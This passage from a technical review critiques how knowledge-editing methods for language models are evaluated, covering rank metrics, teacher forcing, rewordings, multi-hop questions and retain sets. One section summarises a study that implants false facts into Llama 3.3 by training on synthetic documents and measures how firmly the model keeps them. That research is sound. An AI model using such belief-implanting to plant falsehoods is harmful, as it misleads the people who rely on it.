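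The other two measure how far the mean rank moved. Let R be the mean rank of the target facts and S the mean rank of the retain set:

- ER_roc = |R_after − R_before| / R_before
- RK_roc = |S_after − S_before| / S_after

The subscript "roc" stands for "rate of change". A good update has a high ER_roc, because the ranks of the target facts should change a lot, and a low RK_roc, because the ranks of the retained facts should stay the same.

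If two target facts move from ranks 3,000 and 5,000 to ranks 1 and 7, Succ@1 and Succ@3 are both 0.5. The mean rank falls from 4,000 to 4, so ER_roc is 0.999. If four retained facts move from ranks 1, 1, 2 and 2 to ranks 1, 3, 2 and 24, three of the four stay in the top three, so RK@3 is 0.75. Their mean rank rises from 1.5 to 7.5, so RK_roc is 0.8.

RK@k compares how many retained facts rank in the top k before and after an update, without tracking individual facts. This makes no difference with the published retain sets and k = 3, because every fact starts in the top three and can only stay or leave. It would matter for RK@1 on the same facts. Suppose 700 of 1,000 retained facts start at rank 1, and an update pushes 100 of them down while lifting 80 others from rank 2 to rank 1. RK@1 is then 680/700, or 0.97, although 14% of the facts that started at rank 1 are no longer there.

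### Six ways to update the model

Cheng and colleagues compared fine-tuning all of BERT's weights with five other methods. K-Adapter trains a small added module and was not designed for editing. CALINET adds memory, while KE (De Cao and colleagues' editor) and MEND use predictor networks.

KGEditor, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, combines added memory with a predictor network. It places an extra layer next to one of BERT's feed-forward layers, which researchers believe store much of a model's factual knowledge, and adds the two outputs together. A second network reads the query, the old answer and the new one, and computes a change to the extra layer's weights:

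ΔW = σ(η) · (α ⊙ G + β).

G is the gradient. The network outputs α, which strengthens or weakens each entry of the gradient (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), and β, which adds an offset. σ(η) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the whole change. The original layer keeps its weights.

The results on FB15k-237 were:

| Method | Edit: Succ@1 | Edit: Succ@3 | Edit: RK@3 | Add: Succ@1 | Add: Succ@3 | Add: RK@3 |
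|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.472 | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.906 | 0.976 | 0.223 |
| K-Adapter | 0.329 | 0.348 | 0.001 | 0.871 | 0.981 | 0.000 |
| CALINET | 0.328 | 0.348 | 0.353 | 0.714 | 0.870 | 0.034 |
| KE | 0.702 | 0.969 | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.884 | 0.926 |
| MEND | 0.828 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.517 | 0.745 | 0.499 |
| KGEditor | 0.866 | 0.986 | 0.874 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.899 |

For edits, KGEditor stores the most facts, and KE keeps slightly more of the retain set than KGEditor does. Fine-tuning does badly at both, because it ranks fewer than half the new answers first and about 3,200 of the 7,051 facts in the retain set drop out of the top three.

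For additions, fine-tuning puts more new facts in first place than any other method, but it pushes 78% of the retain set out of the top three. K-Adapter stores almost as many new facts but loses nearly all of the retain set. KGEditor's Succ@1 is 11 points lower than fine-tuning's, but it keeps four times as many old facts. On the success scores alone, fine-tuning is the best method for additions and KGEditor is the best for edits.

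The differences between methods were smaller on WN18RR:

| Method | Edit: Succ@1 | Edit: Succ@3 | Edit: RK@3 | Add: Succ@1 | Add: Succ@3 | Add: RK@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.758 | 0.863 | 0.847 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.554 |
| K-Adapter | 0.638 | 0.752 | 0.009 | 0.898 | 0.978 | 0.002 |
| CALINET | 0.538 | 0.649 | 0.446 | 0.832 | 0.913 | 0.511 |
| KE | 0.599 | 0.682 | 0.935 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.975 |
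| MEND | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| KGEditor | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.956 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.956 |

Here the choice of k changes the winner. KGEditor has the best Succ@1 for edits, but fine-tuning has the best Succ@3.

The paper also reports training time and the number of trained parameters, and KGEditor trains fewer parameters than KE or MEND.

### Why fine-tuning did worse on edits

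Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning struggles with edits because the graphs contain many relations in which one subject has several objects and one object has several subjects. They think training on more of these facts confuses the model about which object goes with which subject. They believe additions are easier because the facts are new to the model, and fine-tuning naturally absorbs new facts at the expense of old ones.

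They conclude that specialised editors are needed, and in their tables KGEditor and MEND beat fine-tuning on both Succ@1 and RK@3 in both edit datasets. But they also write that all the editors outperform fine-tuning and K-Adapter on edits, which their tables contradict. CALINET scores below fine-tuning on both measures for edits to both graphs, and KE's Succ@1 on WN18RR is 0.599, against 0.758 for fine-tuning.

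The paper's explanation for the gap between edits and additions is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from at least two others. One is that the corrupted training data taught the model a wrong answer for every edit, and those wrong answers interfered with the edits.

The other is a difference in scoring. The benchmark scores edits on the test split but additions on the training facts, because the added facts have no test split. Scoring on the training facts is reasonable if the goal is to store a particular list of facts. But the two success rates then measure different things, and part of fine-tuning's rise from 0.472 to 0.906 could come from the change of split. The scores of KE, MEND and KGEditor on additions are also harder to interpret. Each of these methods trains its predictor network on the same 2,000 facts that it is later tested on, so a high score doesn't show that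 the trained network could add a fact outside that set.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of facts they edited at once on E-FB15k237, from 1 to 32. Succ@1 fell for every method as the number grew. RK@3 stayed roughly stable for KE and KGEditor but dropped noticeably for MEND. Cheng and colleagues attribute the stability to the feed-forward layers that KE and KGEditor modify, which they say can accommodate more edited facts. That may be right, but testing it would require running the same editor on different layers, and they varied only the number of edits. Succ@1 scores from two experiments are comparable only if both edited the same number of facts at once.

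### What the changes in mean rank conceal

ER_roc is close to 1 for every method in the benchmark because the target facts start far down the ranking. If their mean rank starts at 2,500, for example, K-Adapter's ER_roc of 0.926 means that their mean rank after editing is 185. K-Adapter ranked the right answer first for only a third of the facts, so its ER_roc is not a 93% success rate.

Both rates are more informative when converted back into ranks. The table shows these ranks for edits to FB15k-237 under two assumptions: that the target facts started at a mean rank of 2,500, which is about the lowest the filter allows, and that the retained facts got worse.

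| Method | ER_roc | Mean rank left, from 2,500 | RK_roc | Growth in mean rank of retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.998 | 5 | 0.977 | 43 times |
| K-Adapter | 0.926 | 185 | 0.999 | about 1,000 times |
| CALINET | 0.937 | 158 | 0.997 | about 330 times |
| KE | 0.999 | 2.5 | 0.685 | 3.2 times |
| MEND | 0.954 | 115 | 0.993 | about 140 times |
| KGEditor | 0.999 | 2.5 | 0.635 | 2.7 times |

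RK_roc values of 0.977 and 0.999 differ by only 0.022, but they correspond to growth factors of 43 and about 1,000. Because of rounding, a published value of 0.999 could correspond to any factor from about 670 to 2,000.

A model could also get a high ER_roc without storing any facts. The earlier example model, which could only tell cities from other entities, gave the right city an average rank of 100.5. An improvement from a mean rank of 2,500 to 100.5 gives an ER_roc of 0.960, higher than MEND's.

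The converted values do show how far failed edits were from succeeding. MEND put 95% of the edited facts in the top three, so its mean rank of 115 comes almost entirely from the other 5%. Those facts must have an average rank of about 2,300, which means MEND's failed edits barely moved the right answer. KE put fewer facts in first place than MEND did (70% against 83%), but the same calculation gives its failures an average rank of only a few dozen. This difference matters to an experimenter who plans to train a little longer, and neither Succ@1 nor ER_roc shows it directly.

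The same analysis applies to the retain set. Its facts all start in the top three, so their mean rank before the update is between 1 and 3. After fine-tuning, the facts that left the top three must have an average rank between 90 and 285. For MEND, the range is about 570 to 1,700. MEND displaced fewer facts than fine-tuning did (25% against 46%), so it scores better on RK@3, but it pushed them much further down, so it scores worse on RK_roc.

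Both formulas take an absolute value, so they don't show whether ranks improved or got worse. If an update worsened the mean rank of the target facts from 2,500 to 4,995, ER_roc would be 0.998, the same as the value for fine-tuning. Succ@k would show that failure. For retained facts, the direction can sometimes be worked out. After fine-tuning, 46% of them rank fourth or worse, so their mean rank is at least 2.37. Since it was at most 3 before, an improvement could give an RK_roc of no more than 0.27, so the published 0.977 must mean that the ranks got worse. But KE's RK_roc for edits to WN18RR is 0.041, which could mean that the mean rank of the retained facts grew by 4.3% or shrank by 3.9%, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

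The denominators also differ. ER_roc divides by the mean rank before the update, and RK_roc divides by the mean rank after it. As long as target facts rise in the ranking and retained facts fall, each formula divides by the larger of the two means, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. If the ranks move the other way, the scores can exceed 1. For example, if the mean rank of retained facts improves from 3 to 1, RK_roc is 2, which would look like severe damage. Reporting the mean ranks before and after the update would avoid all of these problems.

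The ranking of the methods depends on the score. The leaderboard on the project's website, ZJUNLP's *KGE Editing*, lists KGEditor first, KE second and MEND third for edits to FB15k-237. Succ@3 and RK_roc give that order. Succ@1 would put MEND ahead of KE, and RK@3 would put KE ahead of KGEditor.

Cheng and colleagues also used ER_roc and RK_roc to compare the fill-in-the-blank version of the BERT-based graph model with a version that reads a complete triple as text and judges whether it is true. They report that editing works better with the fill-in-the-blank version. Given how ER_roc and RK_roc behave, a comparison by Succ@k and RK@k would be more convincing.

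### When a question has several right answers

RK@3 still counts a fact as retained when it falls from first place to third. If every retained fact slipped from first place to second, RK@3 would still be 1.000, although the model's top answer would be wrong every time. But a fact that slips from third place to fourth counts as lost, even if its probability hasn't changed and another entity has moved above it.

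That second case is common in relations with many right answers. One of the edits that Cheng and colleagues illustrate starts from the triple (Mila Kunis, type of union, domestic partnership) and replaces Mila Kunis with Marc Shaiman. Many people are in domestic partnerships, so both names could be correct. If the entity that the model ranked first was also a right answer, the "corrupted" training fact was true, and the edit taught the model to rank it lower.

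Ranking makes such conflicts unavoidable if the other right answers stay in the candidate list. Suppose the top three answers to a question are all right and all belong to the retain set. An update that correctly lifts a fourth right answer to first place pushes one of them out of the top three, so RK@3 for that question falls to 0.67 even though the model has forgotten nothing. Filtering out the other right answers prevents this, but it also hides cases where one right answer has pushed another down the ranking. Cheng and colleagues list relations with several right answers as an unsolved problem, and warn that an edit can bias the model towards the edited entity at the expense of other valid ones.

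Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their example, a model ranks "chemist" too low among Marie Curie's occupations and puts "physicist" tenth. Lifting "chemist" into the top ten pushes "physicist" to eleventh, even though its score hasn't changed. Because "chemist" now scores higher in general, it may also rise in Einstein's ranking and displace a correct answer.

Their main experiment used two older graph models, DistMult and ComplEx, which represent each entity as a vector. For each of 1,000 facts per model, they changed the right answer's vector just enough to bring that answer into the top ten. Every edit succeeded, but only 23% left the other known answers for the same relation undisturbed. On average, an edit pushed 14 or 15 of those answers out of the top ten.

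The damage they found depended heavily on which facts they checked. In a sample of 300 edits to DistMult, they found no damage among facts that had the edited entity as their answer. But 243 of the edits did damage among the other right answers to the edited question, and 262 did damage across all questions with the same relation. A retain set drawn from a whole graph, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, will contain relatively few facts that share a relation with any particular edit, so its average score can stay high even when an edit damages other facts with the same relation.

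Lai and colleagues tried to prevent damage entirely with a method that rules out every change to the edited entity's score in the questions it wants to protect. It caused no damage, but brought the right answer into the top ten in only 1.3% to 1.4% of cases. Each protected score removes one direction in which the vector may move, unless earlier constraints have already removed it. The vectors had 256 dimensions, and a common relation can supply thousands of protected scores. For 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, the constraints used up all 256 dimensions, so the vector could not change at all.

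A compromise that protected only the most important directions did much better. It succeeded without damage in 33% to 35% of cases, and each edit displaced 1.2 or 1.3 answers on average.

These percentages depend on the evaluation rules. When Lai and colleagues filtered out the other correct answers before ranking, the compromise method's rate of success without damage rose to about 79%. On DistMult, the unfiltered rate was 64% when they protected 500 facts per relation and 30% when they protected all the training facts. An all-or-nothing score falls as the retain set grows because each added fact is another that could be damaged. RK@k has the advantage of avoiding this built-in trend because it averages over facts.

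### What later researchers kept

Lai and colleagues also re-ran KGEditor on Cheng and colleagues' edits to FB15k-237 and closely reproduced the published success rates, with 85.9% of right answers ranked first and 98.7% in the top three. But 12.4% of the edits pushed at least one known answer for the same relation out of the top ten. This figure can't be compared with the 12.6% of retained facts that KGEditor lost according to RK@3, because it is a share of edits rather than facts.

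Their own evaluation still ranks target and retained facts before and after an update, but it replaces the two rates of change with a count of displaced answers, reporting the mean, 95th percentile and maximum. It also adds the share of edits that succeed without any damage. A method can score well on retention by changing nothing, or on Succ@k by making edits that damage other facts, but neither raises this share.

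Research on ordinary language models has mostly used accuracy instead of rank. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) defines success rate as the share of edits that take effect, and drawdown as the loss of performance on a test set after the last edit. These correspond roughly to Succ@1 and 1 − RK@1, but they don't require a candidate list and can't detect partial learning.

Cheng and colleagues' retain set contains only facts that the model already ranked highly, and a later study shows why this is useful. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked the retain-set questions in zsRE, a widely used question-answering dataset for testing edits. An unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave answers consistent with the dataset's for only about 33% of them, so the rest could not be used to measure whether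 editing made the model forget correct answers.

Liu and colleagues compare the original and edited models without using the right answers. They take the k tokens that each model considers most probable after a question and report the share that appear in both lists. In one experiment they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the Llama model with MEMIT, an editor that computes weight changes for many facts at once. They varied the strength of the penalty that protects other knowledge over a 10,000-fold range. The two usual scores for unrelated facts changed by less than 3 percentage points, while the overlap for k = 1 fell from 95.4% under the strongest penalty to 74.1% under the weakest. The overlap score is more sensitive, but it counts any change in the top tokens as damage, even a change from a wrong answer to a right one, which RK@k would not count as damage.

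*SetKE* (2025) addresses the problem of several right answers with EDITSET, a dataset covering 710 Wikidata relations and made up entirely of facts whose subject and relation have more than one object. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* found signs that edits do more widespread harm when the subject is linked to many objects. A benchmark that excludes such facts may therefore make editing look safer than it is.

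The biggest omission in Cheng and colleagues' design is that it doesn't test whether the model can use what it has stored. Test queries have the same form as training queries, and the answer is always a single entity token. Newer benchmarks such as MQuAKE, as *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes it, test the consequences of an edit. For example, after an edit that makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the model should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is.

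## From a high rank to an answer the model gives and uses

A right answer at rank 1 has only beaten the other names on a list. People who question a model supply no list. They may also word the question differently from the training data, or need something that follows from the fact rather than the fact itself. Researchers have stricter tests for these situations. For an update that makes Lyon the capital of France, the tests look like this:

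| Test | Prompt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The capital of France is | Lyon scores highest among the listed cities |
| Free generation | The capital of France is | The model writes "Lyon" |
| Rewording | The city that is the capital of France is | The model writes "Lyon" |
| Other request form | - Capital of France: | The model writes "Lyon" |
| Inference | Which region is the capital of France in? | The model writes "Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes" |

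### Why the top candidate may not be the reply

Palit and colleagues' experiment showed one reason a model may not give the answer it ranks highest, which is that its most probable continuation may not be an answer at all. Another reason is that a model writes one token at a time. Under greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, the program always appends the most probable next token. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a company's head office with "Boston" at a probability of 0.4 and "San" at 0.5, and after "San" it splits evenly between "Diego" and "Jose". Boston ranks first among the cities, at 0.4 against 0.25 each for San Diego and San Jose. But greedy decoding picks "San" first, so the model cannot answer "Boston".

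This effect seems small for short answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 hard factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Choosing the most probable sampled answer instead of the greedy one raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.3%.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Many papers on knowledge editing report an accuracy without ever letting the model write. They use teacher forcing, which means that the program feeds the model the right answer's earlier tokens while scoring each later one. If the answer has tokens a₁ to a_T and q is the question, the usual score is

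match ratio = (number of positions t where the top prediction after q, a₁, …, a_{t−1} is a_t) / T.

Suppose a model is asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the correct answer, Horacio Coppola, is two tokens, one for each name. The model's top prediction for the first token is "Juan". The program still feeds it the correct token, "Horacio", and the model then predicts "Coppola", so the match ratio is 0.5. In free generation, the model has to continue from "Juan", so its answer is wrong.

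Teacher forcing inflates scores when partly right answers get credit. It can't make a wrong answer count as completely right, at least with greedy decoding. If every top prediction is right under teacher forcing, greedy decoding produces the same tokens, because the text so far is identical at each step. Teacher forcing also hides whatever the model would have written after the answer, because scoring stops at the last right token.

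In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices matter by re-testing six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Their more realistic test puts task instructions before the question, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and has another language model judge the reply. On QAEdit, a collection of real questions that the unedited models had answered wrongly, average success fell from 95.6% under the old test to 38.9%. The choice of dataset explains little of this drop, since the average also fell from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE.

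The new test also changed the ranking of the methods. On QAEdit with Llama 3, a fine-tuning method called FT-M scored 100.0% under the old test and ROME scored 98.7%. Under the new test, ROME scored 69.1% and FT-M scored 56.0%. GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, fell from 99.9% to 1.8%.

Yang and colleagues then changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and the same Llama 3 model:

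| Scoring | FT-M, question only | FT-M, with instructions | ROME, question only | ROME, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, match ratio | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.985 | 0.930 |
| Free generation, match ratio | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.967 | 0.851 |
| Free generation, model as judge | 1.000 | 0.751 | 0.954 | 0.783 |
| Same, without cutting the reply to the answer's length | 0.202 | 0.528 | 0.478 | 0.556 |

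They name teacher forcing and cutting the reply off at the end of the answer as the main causes of overestimation. In these figures, cutting the reply matters more. When FT-M received the bare question, switching from teacher forcing to free generation did not lower its score, but letting it write past the end of the answer lowered the score by 80 points.

One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, a model began with the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In the first case, the model clearly has the fact but fails to stop, so the realistic score combines failures to store a fact with failures to end a reply. A developer who wants to deploy the model should count both. A researcher who wants to know what the update stored would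 learn more from checking whether the reply begins with the right answer. Reporting two scores is a reasonable compromise, and O'Neill and colleagues do something similar with strict and lenient accuracy.

### Rewordings and longer answers

A model that has learned only one sentence can still score well on free generation from the training prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with knowledge editing on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps. They fine-tuned with a constraint to limit side effects, and reported the best of several constraint strengths. They also adapted the editor MEMIT to LLaDA, then corrected it to optimise each edit for partly filled answers as well as blank ones. The scores below come from 500 CounterFact edits.

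| Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Adapted MEMIT | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Corrected MEMIT | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning is the best of the three on the prompt used in training and by far the worst on rewordings of it. The model's average on six broad tests was 76.3 before fine-tuning and 76.2 after, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the gap.

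Fine-tuning does not always generalize this badly. In the later fine-tuning study by Yang and colleagues, FT-M with ordinary passes through the data succeeded on 99.9% of CounterFact edit prompts with both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On rewordings of those prompts, it succeeded on 75.1% with Llama and 35.4% with Qwen. On zsRE rewordings, it succeeded on 91.8% with Llama. These differences could not be predicted from success on the training prompts, which was nearly perfect in all three cases. Each fact had only one question-and-answer pair in training, and Yang and colleagues suggest adding more varied examples.

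CounterFact is also a weak test of free generation because about 98% of its new objects are a single token in LLaDA's tokenizer, so the model almost never has to write a longer name. Park and Jo therefore took facts with longer answers from another dataset, KAMEL. As the answer grew from one token to four, the success rate of adapted MEMIT on edit prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.27 on LLaDA, while that of ordinary MEMIT on Llama 3 fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. One failed edit produced "dance" instead of "trance", which has the tokens "tr" and "ance".

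They also found that giving LLaDA part of the right answer can make it do worse. They selected edits for which the model predicted every token correctly when the whole answer was blank, then filled in the correct first token. In 33% to 53% of these cases, depending on answer length, the model then got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong. Adapted MEMIT had optimised the edit only for a completely blank answer. Teacher forcing is therefore not always the easier condition, and a score from one way of generating text may not apply to another.

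### Request forms that the model learned earlier

Suppose a model completes "The capital of X is" correctly but fails after "- Capital of X:". It may have stored the fact too weakly, or it may have stored it well but not learned to retrieve it after that kind of prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They use the term "request forms" for the different ways of asking for a fact.

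They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy saw the same facts in five forms, including statements, questions with answers, and short entries such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text that gave 1,000 new facts as statements. The test covered 300 of the new facts, and a reply counted as correct if it began with the right capital. The table gives averages over eight runs.

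| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

Only the top prompt had appeared in training. Both copies went through the same second stage, so the differences must come from the first stage, which contained none of the tested facts. The statement-only copy still scored 0.000 on the list prompt after training four times as long on the new facts.

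The statement-only copy has the same problem when candidate answers are ranked. Jang and colleagues also checked whether the right capital came first among 2,000 candidates, and the gap between the statement and list prompts again approached its maximum of 1. A model can therefore generate an answer after one prompt but fail to rank it first after another, so the wording of the prompt can matter more than whether the test uses ranking or generation.

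The first stage seems to have taught the model a way of answering that works for any fact. Average accuracy on the two colon prompts still rose from 0.012 to 0.681 when the first-stage examples gave every country a wrong capital, and to 0.944 when they were about currencies. Mixing a few facts in other forms, such as questions and lists, into the second stage also helped, far more than adding paraphrases did. Writing 5% of the new facts in the five forms raised list accuracy on the *other* new facts to 0.381, while writing 5% of them as reworded statements raised it only to 0.003.

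To check that the statement-only copy had stored the facts, Jang and colleagues changed its internal activations at the last token before the answer. Copying in activations from the statement prompt raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0.000 to 0.963. Activations from a statement prompt about a different country raised it to 0.951, so the copied activations can't have carried the answer. Copying activations from the list prompt into the statement prompt lowered accuracy on the statement prompt from 0.997 to 0.023.

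These results come from small models and artificial facts, and the size of the gap depends on the model's earlier training. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.603 on the list prompt even after a statement-only first stage. A chatbot trained on many kinds of instructions may show an even smaller gap. But an experimenter comparing two base models after the same update should test several request forms, because differences in the models' earlier training may otherwise look like differences in how well they learned the facts.

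### Testing what follows from a fact

A model could answer every direct question about an edit and still fail to use it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to test this. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark makes six kinds of check:

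- Logical generalization: Carminowe's siblings now include Prince.
- Composition through the new object: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Composition through another subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
- Subject aliasing: "Prince Roger Nelson" has the new sibling too.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
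- Relation specificity: Prince's mother hasn't changed.

The last two checks test locality on facts very close to the edit. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models and found poor results on most of the checks, though larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that the two kinds of composition are the hardest, and that accuracy falls further as a question needs more steps.

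*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on such chains. Each question links two to four facts, such as "Who is married to the British prime minister?", and an update changes at least one of them. The researchers kept only chains in which the unedited GPT-J could recall every fact. The percentages below are for GPT-J. The unedited model's answers count as correct if they match the facts before the edit.

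| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chain question right | Chain question right, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT stored nearly all the edits, but the model then answered only 7.0% of the chain questions correctly, even though a chain counted as correct if the model got any one of three wordings right.

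The unedited model (top row) recalled every fact in every chain but still got most of the chain questions wrong, so its score of 40.5% is a fairer ceiling than 100%. ROME reached 18% of the unedited model's score, and 50% when the model wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that part of the problem is combining facts without intermediate steps. Fine-tuning failed to store more than half of the edits, so its score is weak evidence about inference.

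A model can answer a chain question wrongly because it gets the edited fact wrong, gets an unedited fact wrong, or fails to combine them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore reports separate accuracies for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the whole question on a subset of MQuAKE. It also distinguishes questions where the edited fact comes first from those where it comes second.

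RippleEdits instead excludes failed edits, testing consequences only for edits that pass an initial check. This can make a better editor look worse. Park and Jo's correction for longer answers raised the pass rate on LLaDA from 18% to 58%, but the score for logical generalization fell from 0.33 to 0.14. On the facts that both versions edited successfully, both scored 0.33. The score probably fell because the corrected editor brought harder facts into the average, but only nine of the shared facts had a logical generalization test, so the equal scores are weak evidence. Papers should always report the pass rate next to a score for consequences.

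### How firmly the model holds the fact

A model may use a new fact in its reasoning but abandon it as soon as someone objects. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in original training. The paper tests whether the model applies the fact in indirectly related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activations resemble those for true statements.

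They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared three methods:

- a persuasive system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged;
- AlphaEdit, a knowledge editor that computes a weight change;
- LoRA fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

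The experimenters gave the model indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and document-trained models mostly used the false fact, while the AlphaEdit model mostly didn't. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because each fact came with a story of several paragraphs, which the experimenters had to split into one-sentence edits.

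The experimenters challenged each fact by telling the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often stopped asserting the fact, while the document-trained model usually continued to assert it, except for some facts that contradicted basic science or history. Even for a single fact, the result could depend on the test. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but marked it as false when the task was to find errors in a text.

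For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. It classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether they were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. Since the model often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, passing this probe is weak evidence that a model holds a fact firmly. A stricter probe, trained with implanted facts among its examples, could still identify most of the false implanted facts, though not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this probe may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

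### Answers the model can recognise but doesn't write

Free generation can also underestimate what a model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a question as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer),

and compute it with different ways of scoring. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer, and that they trained on other questions.

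One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight right-wrong pairs. By output probability, Gemma 2 ranked "BMW" first, "Volvo" second and "Volvo Buses" last, so K was 3/8. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, ranking the answers by the probability of "True" gave a K of 5/8. The probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 1.

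Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The study calls this gap hidden knowledge. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

In these extreme cases the right answer has a very low output probability, so the rank-based scores that benchmarks normally use would miss it too, and sampling more replies is unlikely to produce it. The study covers only facts from the models' original training, so how often fine-tuning stores a new fact in this hidden form is still unknown.

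### Choosing a test for the purpose

The right answer's rank on the training prompt is a good measure of whether training has begun to work, because it improves before the model can write the answer. Comparing just the new object with the old one takes even less compute, but it suits only a quick check that the old answer has become less likely relative to the new one.

A test for a question-answering product should use the same instructions as the product, let the model generate freely until it stops, and include prompts in the forms that users write. A team that relies on teacher forcing with the training prompt may pick the wrong method, as the reversal between FT-M and ROME shows.

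If the model has to reason with the new fact, the right test is chain questions, together with questions about each link and the unedited model's score on the same chains. Challenges and debates are worth the extra work when users are likely to dispute the fact, or when a developer needs the model to act on it over a long task. Probes require labelled training examples and access to the model's activations. They help a researcher find out what the weights contain, but a high probe score is no reason to expect that users will get the right answer.

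## Measuring forgetting of facts that should stay the same

An update can store new facts perfectly and still damage others. Nobody can test everything a model knows, so experimenters test a sample of facts, called the retain set, before and after the update. The amount of forgetting they measure depends on which facts are in the sample and what counts as a change.

### Choosing the retain set

Suppose an update makes Lyon the capital of France. Each kind of retain fact can detect a different side effect.

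| Facts in the retain set | Example | Side effect they can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Official language of France: French | The update has changed other answers about France |
| Same relation | Capital of Spain: Madrid | The model gives Lyon as the capital of other countries |
| Same old object | City of the Louvre: Paris | "Paris" has become less probable as an answer to anything |
| Distant | Author of *Dracula*: Bram Stoker | Training has harmed recall in general |
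| Random | Mostly distant facts | Average damage across the whole collection |

A random sample estimates the average damage but gives little information about facts close to the target. If 200 of the 400,000 facts in a collection are capitals, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 39% chance of containing even one. Testing only close facts can't show how far the damage extends. To show that an update is local, an experimenter needs to test both close and distant facts and score the two groups separately.

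Facts that follow from the update don't belong in the retain set. After the France edit, the capital lies in a different region, so a model that still outputs the old region has failed to apply the update.

If the test set is limited to facts that the model got right before fine-tuning, it measures only forgetting, but it can miss the spread of an edit to other facts, as the Robert Millikan example showed.

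A single right answer is weak evidence that the model had stored a fact. Zhang and colleagues ask each question once before the update, whereas Kaplan and colleagues ask it 20 times, with different example questions in the prompt, and keep the fact only if the model is right every time. This removes lucky answers, but it also removes facts that are stored less firmly, which Kaplan and colleagues found are easier to lose.

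### Why exam scores miss lost facts

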